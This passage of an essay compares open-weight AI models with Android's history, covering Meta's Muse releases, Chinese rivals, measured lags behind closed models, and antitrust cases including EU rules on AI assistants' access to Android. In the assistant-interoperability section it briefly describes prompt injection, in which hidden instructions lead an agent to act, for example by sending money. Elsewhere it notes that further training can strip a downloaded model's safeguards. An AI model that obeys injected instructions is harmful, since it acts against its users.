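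Users still need computing power. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta ran it on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so they fit in the two computers' combined memory. Each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes from memory, which takes 35 milliseconds at Meta's figure of 1.2 terabytes per second. This limits one machine to about 29 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one programmer. A company with thousands of users would have to rent data-centre chips or pay a hosting company.

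A company that hosts a downloadable model can raise its prices or turn a customer away, as Google can with Play Services. A phone maker that lost Play Services had no other supplier, but other hosts can offer the same model weights, so a host's customer can switch without rewriting anything.

A bigger weakness is that a downloaded model doesn't come with future versions. Amazon could keep developing its fork of Android with ordinary programmers, but building the next generation of an AI model takes computing power that few companies have. A company can train an open-weight model to handle its own legal documents better, but it depends on somebody continuing to publish new weights for the next generation.

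*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further, sometimes by accident. Because of this risk, the permanence that attracts customers to open weights worries people who want to restrict access to prevent misuse.

### Meta's return to open weights

Meta is the AI company that people most often compare with Google in Android's early years. It announced its Llama model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Somebody leaked them a week later. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. By 2024, Meta was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models.

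Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for this policy in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama with Linux and complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones. He also argued that Meta could afford to be open because selling access to models was not its business.

That last argument no longer holds. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*) and kept its weights private. By October, Meta was selling access through the Meta Model API and had its own coding tool, Muse Code, so each free copy of its best model might cost it a sale.

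Meta partly changed course on 10 August 2026. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops distilled from Muse Spark, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg justified the change by saying that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world.

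Meta kept the promise. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which was Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, according to Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026). But three days earlier, Meta had launched two stronger models: Muse Wonder, available through the API and Muse Code, and Muse Wonder Full, available only to Muse Code subscribers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

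A rival coding company could therefore download Meta's older model and pay for its newer one, but couldn't build on Muse Wonder Full at launch. Meta's best model was available only in Meta's own products, which is close to what Martin Casado predicted. However, Meta gave no reason for the limit, and a model that is expensive to run may reach an API later.

Meta closed its models in April 2026 without having won anything, then reopened some of them a few months later, which is not the order that critics of Android would expect. Siegler, in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, thinks Meta closed because the closed approach seemed to be winning, and reopened when cheap Chinese models made openness attractive again. On this account, Meta opens up when it needs a way to compete, much as IBM and Apple did in Joel West's study. If that is right, customers shouldn't count on Meta staying open once its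 models lead.

### Older weights and late code

Siegler describes a common American practice of releasing a model, selling it for a while and then opening it. This resembles Google's habit of publishing Android's code after the work was done, because in both cases the owner and its customers or partners get the newest version first.

OpenAI has gone further by making a separate, weaker model free to download. It released the open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, the open model was roughly eight months behind the closed one.

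When Google published a version of Android late, makers of forks eventually got the same operating system that other companies had shipped, but they never got Play Services. An open-weight model released late is still complete, so its main disadvantage is its age. A two-month delay matters little to a company that uses a model to sort invoices, but a great deal to one that sells a coding assistant and competes with Muse Code.

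Meta's licence also contains restrictions that Android's main licence does not. According to Riley, a company that sells Muse Spark Open as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. The licence bans military and critical infrastructure uses and requires products built on the model to carry a label naming it.

The hosting rule could matter a lot, because most businesses will use such a large model through a host. If Meta refused to make agreements with the large hosts, the weights would still be free to download but much harder to use. Hosting companies advertise publicly, so Meta can easily find one that breaks the rule. Other restrictions are harder to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used Llama for military purposes, which its licence forbade.

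Google had an advantage that Meta lacks, because phone makers had no comparable free system with the same apps to turn to if Google published AOSP late. Developers can use someone else's weights if Meta holds back its own, and in 2026 the best alternatives were Chinese.

### Chinese developers

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose which results to publish, so these figures probably overstate how well Kimi K3 compares. But Kimi K3 also beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on a coding benchmark, by 85 points to 76.4, in Meta's own tests, where Meta had an incentive to favour its own model. Models from two other Chinese companies, Z.ai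 and Alibaba, also beat Muse Spark Open on that benchmark, but Muse Spark Open did better than all of these Chinese models at choosing the right tools for a task.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. It also reported that Fireworks, one of the companies hosting Muse Spark Open, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August, so the comparison overstates Fireworks' position, but developers still use such hosts on a very large scale.

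Some Chinese models are not freely downloadable. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) as available only through an API, although Alibaba had released the weights of many earlier Qwen models. Alibaba doesn't seem to have abandoned open weights, since Riley counts its later Qwen3.8 among the open models. Siegler reports that Chinese developers have also begun to adjust their terms.

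Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus had little effect on what developers could download. The model scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, and within three weeks Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. When one company withholds its weights, developers lose little as long as another keeps releasing models that are at least as good. The danger is that the few companies able to train such models will stop releasing weights at about the same time, perhaps because they all want to earn more from their models.

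Larger models also make openness less useful to people with ordinary computers. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need the memory of six of the desktop computers that Meta used, compared with two for Muse Spark Open. Smaller models partly catch up later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

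### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, has the latest measurement of how far open-weight models lag closed ones. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, while the best closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

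The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days before. It was 177 days behind. Amazon's phone failed because it had too few apps, but Ergo doesn't need other companies' apps to work.

Epoch AI used a more cautious method for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method allows for small differences in score that may be due to chance. The average gap was four months. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

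Both methods rely heavily on public tests, which developers can train their models to do well on. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were further behind on the private ones. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, they are also further behind in cybersecurity. Mozilla estimated the gap from the length of the tasks models can complete.

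| What the estimate compares | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

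For a customer's own work, the gap is probably closer to the one measured on private benchmarks than to Raschka's figure, because the customer's tasks won't be on any public test. None of the estimates includes models that companies haven't released, so the gap to the best model in existence is larger still.

Anthropic's safety argument for restricting Claude Mythos 5.2 will weaken once open-weight models match its hacking ability. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, and Mythos was at the frontier when it came out in November 2026, they should catch up to it by about June 2027.

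The gap changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If an open model is L months behind at its release and the next one follows R months later with the same initial gap, the average gap is

L + R/2

If L is three months and a new model comes out every six months, the average is six months, but it rises to nine months if a new model comes out only once a year.

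A US rule could cause such a slowdown. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a US licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get round limits on importing Nvidia's chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to those data centres. Customers would notice the delay, because Moonshot made both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other companies might fill the gap, though. With Ergo available, the fallback in December was about six months behind.

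### What bond markets made of open and closed releases

Investors seem to react differently to open and closed models, although it isn't clear why. Björkegren examined 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025 (23 open-weight and 24 closed) and measured how US government bond yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. Because many of these periods overlapped, Björkegren estimated a separate effect for each day before and after a release, added up the effects where periods overlapped, and allowed for the general trend in yields.

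Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The difference between open and closed releases held up in most checks, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the trend. Neither the models' test scores nor their distance from the frontier explained the pattern, and the results for Chinese open models didn't differ meaningfully from those for others.

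Yields may rise because open models let many more companies invest in their own AI, which leads them to borrow more. Investors may also expect faster growth, or greater danger, from open models. The releases could also coincide with other news, because their dates were not random.

The results support the idea that investors consider openness economically important, but they don't show that open models restrain closed providers. Share prices would be more direct evidence, since an open model that takes away a company's pricing power should reduce the company's value. In 2023 and 2024, shares in large US technology companies fell around open releases compared with closed ones, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares to measure.

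Björkegren also cites more direct evidence from other researchers. Two papers found that open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. One also found that the shares of open and closed models in one online marketplace changed with their relative price and ability, which suggests that the two kinds of model compete for the same customers.

### When an open model limits a closed provider

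An open model can put a ceiling on a closed provider's price. Suppose a completed task is worth V to a customer. The closed model completes a share q₁ of such tasks and the open model a smaller share q₂, and running the open model costs c per task. The customer will pay the closed provider at most

c + (q₁ − q₂)V

In a hypothetical example, a closed model completes 90% of tasks, while an open one completes 84% and costs $2 per task. A customer would pay the closed provider up to $3.20 for a small bug fix worth $20, and up to $32 for work worth $500. The open model limits the price of routine work, but the closed provider can still charge high prices where mistakes are expensive.

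A provider could also keep its best model for its own products, as Meta did with Muse Wonder Full at launch. A competitor would then have to use the open model and make up for its lower quality with a lower price. If the provider's own cost of running its model is k per task, the competitor can match its offer only when

(q₁ − q₂)V ≤ k − c

With k at $4 and the other figures unchanged, the competitor can match the provider on tasks worth up to about $33. If the difference in success rates doubles to 12 points, that limit falls to about $17. If the open model costs as much to run as the closed one, the competitor can match the provider only if its success rate is equally high.

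Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index at 30% of the price. The relevant comparison here is what providers spend to run the models, and that difference is probably smaller because part of the price difference is Anthropic's profit. Open models therefore protect better against a provider that overcharges than against one that withholds its best model.

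Freely downloadable models are already good enough to make it risky to overcharge for ordinary work. Mozilla concluded that either an open or a closed model would do for tasks of up to eight hours. That estimate is too generous for many businesses because it uses the length of task that a model completes only half the time. A company that needs a model to succeed 95% of the time will reach the open model's limits on much shorter tasks.

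Shortages of computing power would weaken the protection by raising c. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the companies that own the largest data centres, and a host that can't rent enough chips has to charge more or turn customers away. It would then cost a provider with its own chips less to close its platform, even though every open-weight model would still be free to download.

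## Can law reopen a platform that has closed?

Open-weight models protect customers only as long as someone keeps publishing good ones. Customers without that fallback may turn to competition law, as Google's opponents did over Android. Google has lost major cases in Europe and the United States, and a second European decision, about AI assistants, takes effect in 2027.

| Case | Start | Main decision | First practical change | Time to that change |
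|---|---|---|---|---|
| European fine | Complaint, March 2013 | July 2018 | New contracts for phone makers, October 2018 | 5 years 7 months |
| *Epic v. Google* | Lawsuit, August 2020 | October 2024 | Outside payments in the US, October 2025 | 5 years 2 months |
| AI assistants on Android | Proceedings, January 2026 | July 2026 | Due by August 2027 | 18 months |

### The European fine

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained about Google to the European Commission in March 2013. In July 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its distribution, anti-fragmentation and revenue-share agreements.

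In 2022, the EU's General Court rejected the finding about the revenue-share agreements, partly because the Commission had denied Google a hearing on important economic evidence. The court cut the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dismissed Google's final appeal.

Google still defended the anti-fragmentation agreements on appeal. The General Court had taken Android's growth as a sign that fragmentation did not threaten its survival. Google replied that the agreements might be the reason Android grew so well, and that the court should have looked at open-source systems that had done less to prevent fragmentation. The objection was reasonable, but the CJEU did not decide whether it was right, because it hears appeals only on points of law and ruled that Google was asking it to reassess the facts. A dominant company must also prove its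 own justification. The General Court had reasoned that Google could keep its own devices compatible without banning forks elsewhere, and that reasoning therefore stands.

The judgment also makes later cases easier to bring. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev explain in *Google Android, the Final Chapter* that the Commission must show that a dominant company went beyond normal competition and that its conduct was capable of shutting out rivals. The Commission doesn't have to reconstruct what would have happened without that conduct. It also doesn't always have to show that the conduct could exclude an equally efficient rival, since network effects may have made it practically impossible for such a rival to enter. According to Clifford Chance's *Google Android* (2026), the Commission had been waiting for the judgment before publishing new guidelines on this kind of abuse.

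In October 2018, before the appeals were decided, Google changed its European contracts so that a maker could sell phones running forks of Android alongside phones with Google's apps. A maker could also license the Play Store without Search and Chrome, but now had to pay for it. The Verge reported that the price could reach $40 per device, and that Google would cover some or all of it for makers that installed Search and Chrome. A maker that left both apps off a million expensive phones might therefore pay $40 million. Google later added a screen that let new Android users in Europe choose a search engine.

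These changes removed much of the risk of trying a fork. In the earlier example of a maker with twenty models, selling one forked model put $95 million of profit on the other nineteen at risk. That threat was gone in Europe, but the forked phone would still have lacked the Play Store and Google Play Services. The Commission had not objected to Google keeping its closed interfaces for compatible devices.

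No large maker built a European business on forks after the change, and Google still had more than 90% of mobile searches in Europe, by StatCounter's estimates. In 2022, FairSearch's lawyer, Thomas Vinje, still described competition as a possibility, saying that phone makers "may open their devices to competition" (quoted in The Express Tribune's *Google loses challenge against EU antitrust decision, other probes loom*).

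Google could afford the fine, which was roughly a quarter of the $18 billion that Oracle's economist estimated Android brought in during 2015.

### Rival stores inside Google Play

Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 after Google removed Epic's game Fortnite from the Play Store for using Epic's own payment system. In December 2023, a jury sided with Epic on every claim, according to ProMarket. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Ryan Whitwam of Ars Technica, who writes that Google had discouraged device makers from promoting or pre-installing other stores and had tried to hide this.

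In October 2024, Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play, share its catalogue of apps with them and allow other ways to pay. Google argued on appeal that rival stores might spread malware, according to the digital rights group EFF. It lost, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend the order. On 29 October 2025, Google began letting developers in the US use other payment systems and link to downloads outside the Play Store.

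A few days later, Google and Epic proposed a settlement that would have spared Google from carrying rival stores. Android Authority's *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (2026) notes that the two companies had also agreed to an $800 million partnership. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist, told the court that the settlement was unlikely to help competing stores overcome their disadvantage in time. A new store has few users, so it attracts few apps, which in turn keeps users away. The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, which left the original order in force.

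Since 22 July, US users have been able to install approved rival stores from Google Play. Those stores can also list apps from Google Play's catalogue, which addresses the shortage Rose described. When a user installs one of these apps from a rival store, the download still runs through Google Play and Google still charges its service fee, according to Google's *Play developers' app and game listings in the US*. A rival can therefore offer a full catalogue on its first day, but it depends on Google for most of the apps. Developers can also withdraw their apps from the shared catalogue.

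Google's first version made rival app stores hard to find and install. At a hearing on 13 August, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and got results for physical shops, including Walmart. According to Stanciuc's *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (2026), Donato gave Google a week to fix the search, including for queries only "70 percent properly phrased". Google also had to remove an extra tap before installation and a banner that Donato thought served no purpose. Donato had already asked for monthly progress reports, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. Without that supervision, Google could have obeyed the order while few users ever found a rival store.

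By early November, only one rival store, Aptoide Games, had appeared in Google Play. In *I downloaded the first third-party app store from Google Play*, Grush (2026) installed it in under a minute but found it rather redundant beside Google's own store. Grush reports that a store must pay Google $15,000 a year for reviews, and more if the reviews cost over $10,000 in a month. Google also audits samples of each store's apps and allows at most 2% to break its content rules.

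Rival stores may not have long to establish themselves, because the order lasts only three years. RevenueCat, which sells tools for managing app subscriptions, counts those years from 1 November 2024, which would have given the stores about fifteen months from their July launch. ProMarket says the order took effect only in November 2025, which would give them about twenty-seven. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on a new store needs to know what happens when the order expires.

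### What Google takes from a $10 purchase

Google lowered its fees as part of its settlement with Epic and kept the cuts after the settlement collapsed. The cuts took effect on 30 June 2026 in the US, the UK and the European Economic Area. Google (2026) told British developers that the changes also addressed concerns raised by the UK's competition authority.

Google previously usually took 30% of a purchase, or 15% from smaller developers, according to FoxData's *Google Play Store Opens External Billing*. It now charges a service fee for distributing the app and a separate 5% for processing the payment, according to *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play* (Feng, 2026). The service fee depends on whether the user first installed or updated the app from Google Play before or after the new fees began. Google takes the following amounts from a $10 in-app purchase.

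| Purchase | Before | Now, with Google's billing | Now, with another payment system in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, new installation | $3.00 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Large developer, existing installation | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| Developer's first $1 million a year | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |

A small developer that keeps Google's billing therefore pays the same as before, and so does a large one whose customers already had the app. Using another payment system saves the developer 50 cents on a $10 sale, but a system that charges 30 cents plus 2% of the price cancels that saving.

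The large developer's saving should grow as new users replace old ones, and some developers can get lower rates by joining Google's quality programmes. The service fee on subscriptions is only 10%. mobilegamer.biz's *Google Play opens up billing options and lowers store fees* predicts that the service fee will fall by around 5% for most large developers that use outside payments. Google started charging for these outside payments in the US on 1 October 2026.

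### One route opens as another narrows

The court was making rival stores easier to install from Google Play. At the same time, Google was introducing developer verification, which will make it harder to install unregistered apps from other sources. TechSpot expects installing Epic's store from Google Play to become much easier than sideloading it.

For Epic, that is a clear improvement. A small non-profit store such as F-Droid may gain little, because it would have to pay Google's review fees to use the new route, and many of its volunteer developers don't want to register for the old one. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle* (2026) argues that Google is now trying to shape how trust works across Android. A judge can strike out a clause that forbids rival stores, but it is harder to object to an identity check that applies to everyone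 and has a plausible security purpose, even if it also makes rival stores less convenient to use.

### Giving other AI assistants what Gemini has

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to avoid long cases by setting duties in advance. It applies to gatekeepers, large companies whose platforms businesses use to reach consumers. Google has had to comply since March 2024. Among other duties, it must let other companies use the same Android features as its own services, free of charge. But this duty is general, so there is still room to argue about what access means in practice. ProMarket notes that the DMA has done less than many expected to open up Android app distribution.

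On 16 July 2026, the European Commission set out what this duty means for AI assistants. It covered eleven features, which its *Alphabet specification proceedings* groups by what they let an assistant do.

| What the assistant needs | Features | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the user to start it | Long press on the home button; wake word | No |
| Information about the user's situation | Apps' data stored on the phone; context-aware suggestions; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Yes, except for live input |
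| The ability to act | Tasks inside apps; screen automation; phone settings | Yes |
| Computing resources | Google's on-device AI models; the assistant's own on-device models; running in the background | No |

Suppose someone driving home wants Claude to order their usual dinner. Claude has to detect its wake word while the phone's screen is off, find the usual order in the data that the delivery app makes available, open the app in a hidden window and fill in the order. Android currently reserves most of these abilities for Gemini. Under the decision, Claude could detect the wake word without certification but might need certification for the remaining steps.

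Google must publish draft certification rules by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. The features are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for different wake words at the same time.

Google's security engineers object that the decision goes too far. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) warn that apps could get continuous access to the microphone and screen without certification. They also object to letting users bypass certification for features such as screen automation, since a scammer could talk a victim into doing so. Another danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and an AI agent follows them. This is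 more dangerous when an assistant controls other apps, because it might send money rather than just give a bad answer.

These risks are real, and they increase with the power of the assistant. The Commission's main safeguard is the user's consent, which is weak protection against a caller who is coaching the user. But Gemini also reads messages and controls apps, so it faces prompt injection too. The objection supports strict tests for all assistants more than it supports reserving the features for Google's. Several of the twelve outside experts who signed the engineers' post work for testing and certification companies, which know the subject well but could gain business from stricter certification.

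Critics on the other side think the Commission gave Google too much control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that the five features subject to certification are among the most valuable to a competing assistant. Google will write the detailed criteria, some of which are as vague as "advanced reasoning capabilities". It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. In its 2025 decision on Apple's iPhone, the Commission had insisted that a gatekeeper could not decide at its discretion which companies benefit.

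Independent companies can also certify assistants, which should limit Google's discretion. But according to *Keeping the Gate*, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google's engineers still complain that the certifiers would act without Google's oversight. Outsiders will also see fewer compliance reports than the Commission first proposed, so they may struggle to tell whether a rejected assistant was dangerous or just a competitor. Requiring Gemini to pass the same tests at an outside laboratory would make that easier to judge.

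*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives a more optimistic assessment of the April draft. It predicts that the draft would prevent Google from monopolising AI services and avoid "a long and ineffective antitrust case". Whether that prediction still holds depends largely on the certification rules, which the Commission added later.

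### Could an AI company be a gatekeeper?

The July decision also requires Google to give other assistants access to Gemini Nano, a small AI model that runs on phones, on equal terms with its own services. This duty exists because Gemini Nano is part of Android, comes pre-installed and is already available to other developers. It doesn't extend to the much larger Gemini models that Google runs in its data centres.

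A coding company that wants access to Claude or GPT would need a different basis for its claim. The DMA applies to a fixed list of services, including operating systems, search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, and the list enacted in 2022 has no category for AI models. The Commission presumes that a company offering a listed service is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds of size and use over three years. The company must have annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and the service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

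Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the gatekeepers the Commission named in 2023 and 2024. But OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, enough that the Commission might be able to treat ChatGPT as a search engine or virtual assistant. That would regulate the consumer product, though, and probably wouldn't oblige OpenAI to sell its models to a coding tool. The cloud category may be more useful, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell other companies' models through their clouds. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers.

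Ordinary competition law covers any product, but its rules against abuse by a single company apply only if that company has market power. EU law requires dominance, which means the company can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. A lasting market share above 50% is usually strong evidence of dominance, and the Commission has generally considered it unlikely below 40%. US courts require monopoly power and usually expect a larger share, often around two-thirds.

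*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reported that Anthropic had 40% of enterprise spending in 2025. That share is at the edge of the range in which the EU might find dominance and well below what US courts usually require. Anthropic might have a larger share of a narrower market, such as models for coding agents. But the lead has changed several times in 2026, and many customers already use several suppliers, so a court would have good reason to doubt that any of the leading companies can ignore its competitors. The case for dominance would be stronger if one company stayed clearly ahead for a few years and customers found it hard to leave.

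### When a company must supply a competitor

Even a dominant company can usually choose its customers. The main European exception comes from the 1998 *Bronner* case, in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The EU's highest court said a refusal would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, it had no objective justification, and the network was indispensable to the publisher's business. The publisher could still use the post, shops and kiosks, so the network was not indispensable, even if the alternatives were worse.

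Most customers of AI companies would fail this test. When OpenAI left Cursor, Cursor still had Claude, Gemini and its own models. Open-weight models make it even harder to call a closed model indispensable.

A newer case about Google could help them. Enel X, an Italian company, had an app for finding and booking electric-car charging points, and Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a dominant company can abuse its position by refusing access to a platform that isn't indispensable, if it did not build the platform only for its own use. Google had opened Android Auto to other companies' apps. It could still refuse if access would endanger security or was technically impossible. Otherwise, it had to make the app work within a reasonable time and could ask for a fair payment.

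An API exists for other companies to build on, so it resembles Android Auto more than it resembles a private delivery network. If a European court accepted that comparison, a customer suing a dominant AI provider would not have to prove that the model was indispensable, and the main obstacle would be proving dominance. The comparison is imperfect because each request to a model uses computing power, while Google mainly had to supply an app template once.

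US law is more favourable to suppliers. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the telephone company Verizon was not liable under competition law for giving rivals poor access to its network. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and turn courts into "central planners". The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket it had long sold with the owner of a fourth, then refused to sell that competitor tickets even at the full retail price. The Court inferred that the company was giving up profit to harm its competitor.

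Like the defendant in *Aspen Skiing*, Anthropic stopped selling to a customer, Windsurf, that was willing to keep paying. But Anthropic could answer that it was short of computing power and had other buyers for it. Anthropic also lacked a monopoly, and the resemblance would matter only if it had one.

Suppliers are more exposed to legal challenge when they attach conditions to a sale. Google lost in Europe over a condition that also covered phones without any of its apps. A dominant AI company that sold its model only to customers that promised not to use a competitor's would face a similar problem. Anthropic's ban on building competing products with Claude is narrower, but a court might ask whether preventing distillation requires banning competing applications as well.

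*Epic v. Google* shows another way to get access. US law did not generally oblige Google to share its catalogue with competitors, but Judge Donato imposed that duty as a remedy after the jury found that Google had broken the law in other ways. If an AI company used unlawful contracts to shut out competitors, a court could similarly order it to supply them.

### Cases and proposals about AI

The best-known competition cases about AI so far concern AI companies' access to other platforms. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that the way Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out other chatbots. Since September 2025, a US court order in a case about Google's search monopoly has barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp,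 and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

In the EU, Google must also start sharing search data in January 2027, and chatbots with search functions can apply for it, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore more likely to benefit than lose from these measures.

Proposals to protect companies that build on AI models are less advanced. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to stop model providers from "picking the winners" among applications. A rule against discrimination could require a provider to offer its newest model to competing coding tools on the day its own tool gets it. Such a rule would have applied to Muse Wonder Full, which Meta at first offered only inside Muse Code. Enforcing it would not require proof of dominance, as a competition case does, but a legislature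 would have to pass it first.

A duty to supply AI models would also be harder to supervise than the Android remedies. The Commission could tell Google to drop a clause from its contracts, and phone makers could then act without Google's help. An AI provider would have to keep serving the customer, so someone would have to set a price and decide who goes without when computing power runs short. The provider could cite the risk of distillation or misuse, and a regulator would need access to its records to check that claim. If the government had restricted the model, as it did in June 2026, a court could not simply order the provider to sell it.

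Speed also matters more for AI models. The fastest of the three Android cases, the DMA proceedings on AI assistants, will have taken about 550 days to change what users can do. At the pace Epoch AI measured, new models would set about ten records in that time. A customer that lost access to the best model at the start might have gone out of business or switched long before the end.

Temporary orders can be faster. Italy opened its WhatsApp investigation in July 2025 and five months later, before reaching a final decision, ordered Meta to suspend its terms. Even five months could be too long for a coding tool that has just lost its main model and doesn't already have another supplier.
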